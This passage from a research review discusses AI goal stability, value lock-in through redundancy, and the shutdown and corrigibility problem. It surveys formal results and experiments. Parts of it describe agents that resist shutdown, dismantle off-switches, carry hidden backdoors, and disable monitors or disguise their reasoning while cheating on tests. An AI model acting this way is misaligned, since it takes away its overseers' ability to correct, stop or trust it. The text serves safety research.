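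Later work made the conditions more exact. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not choose to change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain under that function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Everitt, Filan and colleagues, concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

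*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that some common learning methods don't meet these conditions. A model-free agent learns which actions have led to high reward without predicting their consequences, so it doesn't compare the futures that two goals would produce. A Q-learning agent values each action as if it will choose the best available actions afterwards, so it doesn't account for self-modifications that would make it choose differently. A goal learned from data may also favour its own replacement.

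Even an ideal planner with a motive to keep its goals unchanged may not succeed. It may fail to notice a gradual change, and because of Löb's theorem it may be unable to prove that a more intelligent successor will share its goals.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

In a 2022 report, republished by Forethought as *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values without loss, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They do not say whether anyone will do so.

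Their simplest tool is a majority vote. Someone keeps several copies of a file, compares them at the end of each period and overwrites any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption per period, independently of the others. With three copies, the vote can fail only if at least two go wrong in the same period, which has probability

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

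With $n$ copies, where $n$ is odd, and a corruption chance of $p$, the formula is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

| Copies | Chance of failure per period | Periods until failure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 |
| 3 | 0.03% | about 2,300 |
| 5 | 0.001% | about 70,000 |
| 7 | 0.00003% | about 2 million |

With a fixed number of copies, the hazard stays constant. The owner would need only 25 copies by the billionth period to make the hazard fall as $1/t^2$, which is fast enough to give the file a chance of lasting forever.

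Repairing the copies matters as much as having them. If nobody repairs them for 100 periods, a single copy has a 63% chance of being corrupt, and a majority vote among seven has a 77% chance of failing, because voting is less reliable than a single copy once each copy is more likely to be corrupt than intact.

In a comment that the report cites, Finnveden works through a more realistic case, a petabyte of data kept for a billion years. (A petabyte would hold about 500 AI models of a trillion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter.) He assumes ordinary computer memory has an error rate of about $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ per bit per day. At that rate, an unprotected bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting the whole time without an error. With three copies of every bit and a daily majority vote, about a million errors would still get into the petabyte. With five copies, the chance that every bit survives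 is about 99.99%.

He then accounts for larger accidents, such as an earthquake that destroys a data centre. If each of five sites has a 0.1% chance of disaster per day, and somebody replaces a lost site within a day, the chance that at least one site is always working over a billion years is about 99.96%. This requires 25 times the original storage and a civilisation that keeps supplying electricity and new hardware for all that time.

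Redundancy can protect calculations too. Several machines carry out each step, and the next step uses the most common answer. *AGI and Lock-in* cites work on this going back to John von Neumann in 1952. According to that work, the extra hardware needed to keep the error rate steady grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

### What shared causes do to the result

All these figures assume that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of the corruption comes from causes that affect every copy at once, such as a faulty update. Each copy still has a 1% chance of corruption per period, but the vote now fails in at least 0.1% of periods, however many copies there are. With seven copies, that is about 3,000 times the figure in the table, and the chance of a failure reaches 50% after about 700 periods instead of two million.

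Finnveden's billion-year figure is just as sensitive to any event that destroys all five sites at once. Such an event would have to be rarer than once in about 2.7 trillion years to add less risk than he already counts, and nobody could show that a war or a shared software fault is that rare. Finnveden warns that correlated errors could ruin the redundancy, though he is discussing the voting hardware there.

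*AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. At that rate, a civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and then the animals that eat them. A machine civilisation with nuclear power could keep running until the dust cleared. Against human or AI enemies, the paper assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which could keep enough loyal AI systems running to watch everyone else. Its case for extreme stability therefore depends largely on a world government that nobody can overthrow.

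### When the system has to learn

Error correction makes a program run as written. If the program, as written, changes its goals in response to something it learns, error correction preserves the change.

*AGI and Lock-in* says that any system that acts in the world has to learn new facts and habits, and that its goals may be mixed up with both. Even if the wording of a goal stays the same, the concepts in it may shift. For example, if people could copy their minds into computers, a system told to preserve democracy would have to decide whether someone with ten copies has ten more votes.

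The report's main remedy is for the institution to store the complete original AI system, which understood the goal well, and consult a fresh copy of it whenever a hard decision came up. The copy would have had no time to drift, but it would have to learn enough about the new situation to judge it, and that might sway its values. The institution would therefore brief several copies with the same facts and arguments in different orders and compare their verdicts. If a well-informed copy endorsed something that a less-informed copy firmly rejected after hearing a fair summary, that would be a sign of drift.

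The institution would often return ordinary workers to a state it had tested thoroughly. It couldn't do this with a researcher who needed months of accumulated knowledge, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. If an argument kept dividing the copies, the institution could refuse to consider it. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and technological progress, but then it might not leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

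Majority voting is weakest here because copies of one mind share its blind spots, whereas faults in memory chips can plausibly be independent. If an argument persuades one copy for a bad reason, it will probably persuade most of them. Giving the copies different histories helps against drift that is effectively random, and the report claims no more than that.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think their arguments about storing information and resisting disruption are solid, but they are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. This falls well short of guaranteeing safety, but it challenges the claim that drift is inevitable, because anyone who says every possible design would drift has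 to explain why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's would.

### Neural networks have no goal file

Present neural networks don't keep a goal in a file of its own, which makes it harder to store the goal and compare it with its copies. Training adjusts billions of weights together, and what the model in effect pursues depends on all of them, as does its knowledge of grammar and geography. An agent does have standing instructions in a readable file, but the weights determine how it interprets them.

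A developer can still preserve the whole network, since the weights are easy to copy exactly and any later difference from the copy is easy to find. This is why the report proposes storing whole minds. But the comparison is useful only while the weights stay frozen. Further training will change many of them, and nobody can yet tell from the differences whether the goal has changed or the model has only learned some chemistry. Even freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that the goal stays the same, because notes and long inputs also affect what an agent does, and researchers have measured goal drift in agents whose weights never changed.

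### Landry and Ellen's replies

Landry and Ellen have answered this kind of argument. In a forum exchange, Ellen discussed Shulman's idea of self-replicating space probes that spread as fast as possible and only later work on making life better. Shulman had argued that the extra instructions might take up a billionth of a probe's storage, and that error-correcting codes would make harmful mutations far rarer than in living things.

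Ellen's main objection was that such codes protect stored bits, whereas a probe that could found new civilisations would have to keep learning new ways to act. There is no original to compare this new learning with. Shulman accepted that the codes don't cover changes that come from learning. He said their role was to keep the same programs available for eons, so that those programs could evaluate later changes.

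The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks error-correcting codes are enough, but Shulman and his co-authors don't think so. The dispute is then about how well a preserved original can judge new behaviour. An original that cares about people will reject a plan to remove the oxygen from the air if it gets an accurate description of the plan, but it can't reject an effect that nobody has noticed. A system could keep its goal perfectly for a thousand years and still poison a river by accident. That would be a failure of control, not of the goal, and it leads back to the disputed fifth step in Petillo's summary.

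Landry replied more generally that every alignment method compares outcomes with a standard and corrects the difference, so the limits of error correction apply to all of them. This uses the term "error correction" too broadly. A code that repairs bits and a committee that rejects dangerous plans both correct errors, but a limit on one does not necessarily apply to the other. Landry would have to derive a limit that covers both.

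He also doubted that a short instruction could govern such a large system. He compared it to one person trying to direct 100,000 people shouting at each other in an auditorium. But a small amount of code can have a large effect on a program. A few lines that check a password, for example, can control access to a program of a million lines. His worry makes more sense for an instruction that goes unused for a very long time, since the probe would work just as well if the instruction were lost. Regular comparison with other copies would still reveal the loss.

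The other main reply is that correction can't remove variants it doesn't detect. This hardly matters for stored originals, because an exact comparison finds any difference. But learned behaviour is checked by a test or a judgement, and any variant that passes can survive and spread.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a system that behaves well except when it sees the prime factors of some enormous number. The system could easily check the factors, but testers couldn't produce them, so no test would trigger the bad behaviour. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests supervising the system whenever it receives an input of a kind that nobody could test, or looking for the hidden intention in its internal workings. Ellen notes that someone who controls how a network is initialised can hide a backdoor that no feasible inspection would find. But that takes a deliberate attacker, and selection could produce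 such a backdoor only by accident.

Resets also limit selection. If an undetected variant arises on Tuesday and the institution restores the tested version that night, the variant leaves no descendants. The chance of trouble on Wednesday would be higher only if something survived the reset, and many things would, including notes, new machines and altered landscapes. So this reply is weak against systems that are reset every day and much stronger against an economy that can't be reset.

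Ellen also returns to the single group that breaks the rules, which might overrun the rest because designs that change freely may use resources better than designs that keep checking themselves. Finnveden partly agrees, since keeping 25 bits for every bit a civilisation ever used would take a lot of resources. He thinks it would take few if only some crucial files needed it, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. The report answers that a dominant institution would stop anyone from launching a freely changing design, but Ellen's objection still holds if the rivals are evenly matched.

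### Why a stable goal may be a dangerous one

If all these methods worked, the system would go on pursuing whatever goal it had when somebody fixed it. That is good news only if the goal was right. Suppose a small mistake in the goal leads to catastrophe in some rare situation, which has a 0.1% chance of arising each year. Every copy contains the mistake, so voting between them can't remove it, and the hazard stays at 0.1% for as long as the goal does. (Random drift would be no cure, since few changes to a bad goal make it a good one.)

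The methods that prevent drift also prevent correction. If an engineer repairs the goal in one copy out of seven, the next comparison puts the mistake back, because the vote overwrites any copy that disagrees with the majority, whether the change was an improvement or damage. In Finnveden's scheme, people who wanted to get rid of the stored goal would have to reach all five sites within a day, because any surviving site could rebuild the others.

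A planning agent would also resist changes to its goals. Omohundro warns that even a robot built only to play chess would try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off, and would try to copy itself onto other machines. An agent with a kinder goal would still have a motive to resist. If it wanted to cure as many patients as possible, it would expect fewer cures if people changed its goal, even if they were right to change it.

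*AGI and Lock-in* counts stable institutions with badly chosen, inflexible values as a possible existential risk. It suggests that a better institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. In the example of the seven copies, a repair could carry a signature that all seven accept. Whoever controlled the signature would then control the goal, and a planning agent with some other aim would have reason to stop accepting it. The system would keep allowing such changes only if accepting correction were part of the goal it protects.

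## Designing a system that accepts shutdown and correction

If a system's goal included accepting correction, its makers would not have to get the rest of the goal right the first time. They could watch what the system did and repair it or switch it off when something went wrong. The system would need to be safe only until people stopped or corrected it, and they could correct it as often as necessary.

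Suppose a system develops a dangerous fault about once in ten years. If nobody can correct it and every such fault ends in catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is roughly 10% a year. If people correct 999 faults out of 1,000 in time, the risk falls to 0.01%. But it stays that low only while the system accepts correction. If each new version has a 0.1% chance of losing that disposition without anyone noticing, the chance that it has been lost reaches one half after 693 versions. A persistent system is therefore safe only if its successors also stop on request.

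### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the field the term. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report the damage. It also preserves people's ability to correct it while it builds new subsystems or modifies itself. Soares and colleagues then study a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

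1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its task as well as it can.

Rewarding an agent for shutting down removes its incentive to influence whether people press the shutdown button only if the reward equals what it expects to earn by continuing. If an agent expects 10 points from finishing its task, a shutdown reward of 6 gives it a reason to keep people away from the button, while a reward of 15 gives it a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The reward also has to change whenever the agent's expected score from finishing changes.

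*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) gives up the third condition and makes shutdown the AI's goal. An AI that found a way out of human control would then use it to switch itself off, which would also warn people about what it could do. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, but *Shutdown seeking AI* argues that this problem is less serious than it sounds.

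Utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, adjusts the reward automatically. Let $U_N$ be the utility function for the task, $U_S$ one that rewards proper shutdown, and $a$ the agent's first action. The agent's score is $U_N$ if nobody presses the button, and $U_S + f(a)$ if someone does, where

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

The correction $f(a)$ gives the agent the same expected utility whether or not someone presses the shutdown button, whatever the agent does first. The agent therefore gains nothing by making a press more or less likely, and it still shuts down when someone presses the button.

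But the same correction removes any reason to build successors that stop. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the software is worth 100 points to the task without a stop function and 99.9 with one, because the function takes a little time to write, and that machinery that ignores the button incurs a penalty of 1,000 points under $U_S$. The correction cancels the penalty, so the agent values the unstoppable version at 100 and the stoppable one at 99.9 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it leaves the function out. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain from omitting the function and however large the penalty.

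*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds the same failure in a simple version of indifference. It adds that an agent might dismantle the button because it found a better use for the button's materials or computing power, without any wish to avoid shutdown. Ellen expects selection to remove safety controls because they hold machinery back. A single planner could also discard them for that reason, without selection, if its goal gives them no value.

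A designer could instead make an agent place a very high value on keeping its successors stoppable, but Soares and colleagues doubted that this would be safe either. Such an agent might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They left open how much an agent should sacrifice to keep shutdown possible, and concluded that the shutdown problem had not yet been solved.

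### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried to give the agent a reason to value the switch. In their game a robot wants whatever its user wants, but isn't sure what that is. It has one action in mind, and it can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the user, which is worth whatever the action is worth to her;
- switch itself off, which is worth zero;
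- propose the action and wait, so that she either allows it or switches the robot off.

If a human who can switch the robot off always judges correctly, she allows good actions and blocks bad ones. Waiting for her decision is then never worse for the robot than its other options, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If she switches the robot off, it learns that its plan was bad.

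People make mistakes, however. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and let $e$ be the chance that the user makes the wrong choice. The two main options are then worth

$$\text{acting: } 0.6(10) + 0.4(-10) = 2, \qquad \text{waiting: } 0.6(1-e)(10) + 0.4e(-10) = 6 - 10e.$$

The robot does better by waiting if the user is wrong less than 40% of the time. The table shows what happens as the robot learns more about what she wants and becomes more confident that the action is good.

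| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot waits if the user's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 − 10e | 0.1% |

Suppose the robot believes its action is right with probability $p$, where $p$ is above one half. It defers to the user only as long as it thinks the user's error rate is below $1-p$, which is how often the robot would be wrong if it just acted.

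A system that learns for years will tend to stop deferring on familiar kinds of decision, because its estimated error rate keeps falling while people's stays about the same. If a user is wrong 5% of the time, the system stops deferring once it is more than 95% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the limiting case, in which a robot that is certain of what the user wants defers to the user only if the user is perfectly rational. They don't always regard this as a defect, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

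If the robot's confidence is justified, the user gets more of what she wants when it stops asking. The danger is unjustified confidence, which is the main reason people want an off switch. Suppose the robot is 99% sure of its actions but they are good only 60% of the time, and the user is wrong 5% of the time. Acting at once gets her 2 points on average, while waiting would get her 5.5.

Soares and colleagues had raised a related objection a year earlier. They imagined an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is uncertain only about what satisfies them. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because its makers' mistake is in the part of the goal it is certain about.

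### Can a learning system stay uncertain enough?

A robot defers to its user for longer when a bad action would do much more harm than a good one would do good. If a good action is worth 10 and a bad one is worth −1,000, a robot that is 99.99% sure its action is good will still defer to a user who is wrong just under 1% of the time. If the stakes were equal, it would defer to that user only until it was about 99% sure. But the highest user error rate at which the robot defers still falls as it keeps learning.

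People may also be more reliable when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a user who lets an action worth $U$ go ahead with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $\beta$ measures how erratic she is. If $\beta$ is 2, she wrongly blocks an action worth 1 about 38% of the time, but an action worth 10 only 0.7% of the time. This helps if she can tell what is at stake, which gets harder as the system's plans get more complicated.

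A more durable reason for the robot to defer is that the user may know something about the world that it doesn't, even if it knows her wishes exactly. However, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when each side has private information, giving either side more can make the robot defer more often or less often, even if both are rational and want the same thing.

Designers could keep the robot less certain about what its user wants than its evidence warrants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking its user and becomes too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable to its user when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a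 general agent has a great many.

Some of the errors people appear to make may come from how developers question them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who has to choose between two options she can't compare. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a robot that assumes she always has a preference will take her for irrational. If she could answer "I can't compare these", the robot would have less reason to discount her judgement.

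None of this covers a system that deals with the same people for years. The game has one round, and the user's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that with other sources, the robot might disable its switch, gather the information it needs, and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot must account for its own uncertainty to keep deferring to a fallible person, but leaves repeated interaction for later work. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* also leaves open what happens over many rounds.

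The game also leaves out successors. A robot that valued its user's judgement would presumably want its successor to value that judgement too, but only while it expected her judgement to be better than the successor's.

### Thornley's theorems and his way out

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has proved that the difficulty extends well beyond the utility functions that Soares and colleagues tried. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six assumptions of the first theorem:

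- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences don't run in circles.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between results that it ranks equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, only about what follows.

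Suppose such an agent expects 10 points if nobody presses its button and 4 if someone does. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance of a press, so it expects 7 points on average. Interfering lowers that chance to 10% and raises the average to 9.4, so the agent interferes. According to the theorem, an agent that expects a better outcome without a press will always try to prevent one, and an agent that expects a better outcome with a press will always try to cause one.

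According to Benavoli and colleagues, Thornley also proves that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these two preferences. A third theorem shows that the more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will give up to control the button.

Thornley proposes building an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole course of events until shutdown. Given two ways of spending five hours, the agent prefers the more productive one. It has no preference between running for five hours and running for five years, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to make shutdown come later or earlier.

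Thornley and several colleagues have trained small agents to behave like this in gridworlds, simple games on a grid of squares. The agents collect coins and can reach a button that delays the end of the game. Training rewards them for choosing at random among the available game lengths and for collecting as many coins as possible within whichever length they get. Thorstad reports that the agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

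He thinks a neutral agent gives up too much. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, a neutral agent will play each half of the time and collect 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent will always delay the end and collect 100. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares it only with the best play for each length. The loss has no upper limit, and it would be largest for systems whose work produces benefits over a long time.

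Whether the property survives self-modification depends on how a trajectory's length is measured. If a trajectory ends when the original machine stops, two trajectories of equal length can differ in whether a successor carries on afterwards, and the agent can prefer the one with a successor. If the successor's running time also counts, the agent has no reason to use resources on making a successor run longer. But it also has no reason to use resources on a stop function, which is how the indifferent agent on the building site failed. Thornley's proposal therefore removes a motive for resisting shutdown but doesn't give the agent a reason to keep shutdown possible.

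### Nayebi's ranked values

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts by showing that, if an agent maximises its total reward over time, no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a certain class of environments. These environments have three features: an off action that gives zero reward forever, an action that rewires the reward signal to give more than twice any genuine reward, and disasters that the reward function mistakenly scores above zero. The agent can therefore get more reward by continuing than by shutting down, and the most by rewiring its reward signal.

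The part about rewiring assumes an agent that maximises the reward it will later receive. Everitt and colleagues found that an agent would not rewire itself if it judged the future by its present goal. The part about shutdown applies to both kinds of agent.

Nayebi's remedy is to give the agent five scores in a strict order of importance:

1. waiting for a person's approval, which gains a point, while acting without it or switching itself off loses one;
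2. keeping the off switch in working order;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing the task.

The agent adds up the scores using weights chosen so that lower-priority scores can't outweigh higher-priority ones. For example, with weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 and task scores between −1 and 1, acting without approval loses the agent 20 points compared with waiting, but could gain it at most 19 points on truth, impact and task combined (12 + 5 + 2).

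This total is still a single number that the agent maximises, so ranking the scores does not by itself avoid the impossibility result. The design avoids it because of what the scores reward and which actions the environment allows. If the agent could rewire all five scores, it would have the same incentive as before.

Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the agent always asks for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. Its deference doesn't depend on how uncertain the agent is or how sensible the user is, so learning doesn't reduce it the way it does in the off-switch game. The drawback is that the agent asks about everything. If it takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs ten seconds to judge each one, reviewing a day's actions takes nearly 28 hours.

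Asking the overseer also doesn't help if the overseer answers carelessly. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can be harmful and that a beneficial agent can be incorrigible. To prove that people benefit, he assumes that the overseer always stops the agent when its action would be worth less than shutdown, and that shutdown isn't harmful on average.

In the case of many rounds, he assumes that every new agent inherits the five values unchanged. He therefore assumes, rather than proves, that successors remain corrigible. The theorem also limits the chance that small errors in learning the scores lead to a violation, but this limit is of little use for a persistent system. Its conditions can hold only if the agent values each round less than a tenth as much as the one before. If the agent values each round a twentieth as much, the limit grows about twentyfold with every round. After ten rounds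 the error is multiplied by more than 500 billion, so the limit rules out almost nothing. Agents like this might still behave well for years, but the theorem doesn't prove that they will.

An attacker could also overwrite the values. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. His proof works like the one by Alfonseca and colleagues and has the same limitation, because it also concerns arbitrary agents.

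He then shows that the question becomes manageable over a fixed number of steps. A checker that uses random sampling can certify an agent for that many steps in a reasonable time, without seeing private data or the model's weights. He has in mind the length of present safety tests, which cover a few thousand tokens, or pieces of words. A persistent system would need a new certificate each time the old one ran out, and people would have to be able to stop it if a check failed. At any constant error rate, wrong certificates would also accumulate over time.

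Benavoli and colleagues also rank shutdown above the task, but with an infinite gap, so no amount of task value can justify ignoring an instruction to shut down. This ranking needs a careful definition of what takes priority. If the agent must above all minimise the chance of a failed shutdown, it becomes the agent Soares and colleagues feared, which keeps checking its shutdown switch forever. If it must only obey an instruction once it arrives, the ranking gives it no reason to keep the shutdown channel open or to make its successors obey.

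### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives a method for converting almost any goal into a corrigible version of itself. For example, an agent in a gridworld has the goal of reaching a target. The direct route crosses a square that may trigger a shutdown request, and a detour leads to a button that prevents such requests. Hudson first lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, so taking the detour to prevent them only wastes time. The agent then gets a new reward for each action, equal to what it predicts the action would achieve under the old goal if it refused all requests, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The figures below are illustrative.

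| Action | Value under the old goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 7 | 10.1 |
| Detour to the button, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown if someone requests it. It gets the whole reward when it chooses an action, so what happens to it later doesn't affect its reward. Hudson proves that the new goal doesn't reduce performance before somebody sends a request, assuming the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to its goal.

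The protection covers only the channels that the designers name. In one of Hudson's experiments, the agent was meant to accept requests from the designated channel and disable another source of shutdown. An agent built this way might therefore stop when its operators send the proper signal but guard its power supply against anyone else. The designers would have to choose channels that will still work, and that the right people will still control, decades later.

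The agent also has no reason to look after the channel. Its reward is calculated as if it refuses every request, so it values a working channel and a broken one equally. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage blocking requests if doing so doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channel reduces it at least slightly. But the agent might still take the channel's parts if they were useful for something else, as in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*.

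Hudson extends the method to successors by letting the agent refuse updates on their behalf and penalising it for creating incorrigible ones. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson suggests that a single action, training a neural network on an incorrigible goal, could stand in for the list for now, and leaves a full definition to others. Such a list might be enough for a few years of AI development, but probably not for a system that keeps finding new ways to build things.

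The results on self-modification are stronger. Because the agent receives its reward before it carries out the action, it can't get more reward by changing its own goal or how its reward is calculated. This removes the motive for deliberate tampering, but the agent's goals could still drift without one.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When they were told only to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. As intended, the transformation made the models accept being stopped but did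 not make them better behaved, and they still tried to cheat in 92% of cases.

Hudson criticises Thornley's proposal because it reduces performance and because its agents plan as though they were certain to survive a shutdown command, however unlikely that is.

### Is the shutdown problem as hard as it looks?

Thorstad's main objection is that the shutdown problem doesn't justify the fears of extinction that people use it to support. For those fears to be justified, he argues, agents would have to resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe and people had asked them to stop, not just in some situations.

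He doesn't dispute Thornley's proof, but he points out that nobody in the theorem asks the agent to stop. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running unless somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. A request is also evidence that something is wrong. And an agent that cares about people's wishes would care whether it had ignored a request, whereas Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering.

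Suppose an agent gives its plan one chance in 1,000 of causing a catastrophe, and thinks people would order a shutdown in 95% of catastrophic cases and 1% of harmless ones. If people order a shutdown, the agent should raise its estimate to nearly 9%. If it had started at one in a million, it should raise its estimate to about one in 10,000, which is still plenty of reason to stop if it dislikes catastrophe as much as people do. So the agent can be much more confident that its plan is safe, and still have reason to accept shutdown, than in the off-switch game with equal stakes. This depends on the agent sharing people's view of what a catastrophe is, and Thorstad thinks his opponents must give reasons to doubt that it would.

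He also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in unfamiliar situations. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that performs perfectly in training. For each one that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct several that favour staying on, so shutdown becomes unlikely. Thorstad replies that training doesn't leave behaviour in new situations so open. Someone who has learned not to steal goats will not steal an unattended albino snake, although the case is new. He adds that tests of shutdown behaviour in present models are too few and too narrow to support a general conclusion. (*ShutdownMod* (2026) aims to widen them by turning any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test.)

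Thorstad's criticism shows that these theorems do not prove that capable AI will resist being stopped in an emergency. It is less relevant to a system that persists, because he sets aside whether an agent repairs its safety measures and whether it stays stoppable as it evolves. The proposed designs meet these two conditions least well. His point about generalisation is also most convincing for a model whose situation resembles its training. A system that has rewritten itself for decades may retain little of what it learned about theft or shutdown.

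### What people still have to do

Even a perfectly corrigible system needs people to stop it. Somebody has to notice the danger in time, be willing to act, and be able to withstand the consequences of stopping the system, and the stop has to work. If each of these four conditions held in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, people would fail to stop the system in about a third of cases, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

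Hudson warns that an agent that accepts every update may still do great damage before anyone requests one. This is partly because a fast system can take thousands of actions while a person reads one report. Slow harm can be worse because it can continue after shutdown, just as solvent from a factory stays in the groundwater after the factory is switched off.

An overseer's willingness to shut down a system depends on how many alarms are false and who pays for the shutdowns. If one alarm in 1,000 is real and a shutdown costs a million dollars, stopping every time costs about a billion dollars for each real emergency. That is worth paying if the emergency would kill everyone, but the company that loses the money may see only 999 pointless interruptions. Nayebi assumes that the overseer always stops the agent when it should, which rules out this reluctance.

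Shutting a system down also tends to do more harm the longer it has been running. Nayebi's other assumption, that shutdown isn't harmful on average, may be true of an assistant that drafts letters but false of one that runs a power grid after the engineers who used to run it have retired. Soares and colleagues point out that even defining a safe shutdown is hard for an agent that is moving heavy machinery or storing dangerous materials, since parts of it may have to keep working for days. Operators can limit the harm by keeping manual alternatives in use and practising without the system, but they have to pay for this even in years when nothing goes wrong.

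Finally, people have two ways to stop a system. They can tell it to stop, which works if it is corrigible, or they can withdraw something it needs, which can work even if it isn't. If the machinery is self-sufficient, they have only the first option, so if one of its successors stops being corrigible, nobody can stop it by cutting the power. To keep the second option, people would have to keep running some of the power stations and chip factories themselves, even when machines could do it more cheaply.

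## Limiting how long a system runs, how far it plans and what it remembers

A shutdown order works only if somebody notices the danger and gives the order in time, whereas a limit that designers set beforehand applies even if nobody notices. For example, an agent limited to one-hour runs stops after an hour whether the run went well or badly, and the next run can start from a state that people have tested.

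A bounded agent is an AI system whose designers limit how long it runs, how far ahead it plans, what it remembers, how much it learns after release or what actions it can take. A system can have any of these limits without the others, and each one removes a different premise from the case against persistent AI.

| Limit | Example | Premise it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Every run ends within an hour | One process acts without end | Notes and effects that outlast the run |
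| Planning horizon | Training rewards only the next step | The agent has a motive to protect its own future | Harm done in a single step, and selection without planning |
| Memory | Every run starts without notes | Changes pass from one run to the next | Traces that a run leaves elsewhere |
| Learning after release | The weights stay frozen | The system in use differs from the one people tested | Situations that nobody tested |
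| Scope of action | The agent can draft e-mails but not send them | Nobody can list the system's effects, or it can make its own parts | Misuse of the permitted actions |

Limiting running time is probably the weakest limit on its own, because whatever the system wrote or built remains after it stops. It does make checking easier, as in the proposal for machines guaranteed to halt. Limiting planning addresses Omohundro's argument, in which agents protect their goals because of what they expect to achieve later. It doesn't address Ellen's argument, because selection among parts doesn't require a planner. Limits on memory and learning do affect Ellen's argument, because selection can build only on changes that later copies inherit. A thermostat has no limit on its running time and is safe because of the other four limits.

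### Separate services instead of one agent

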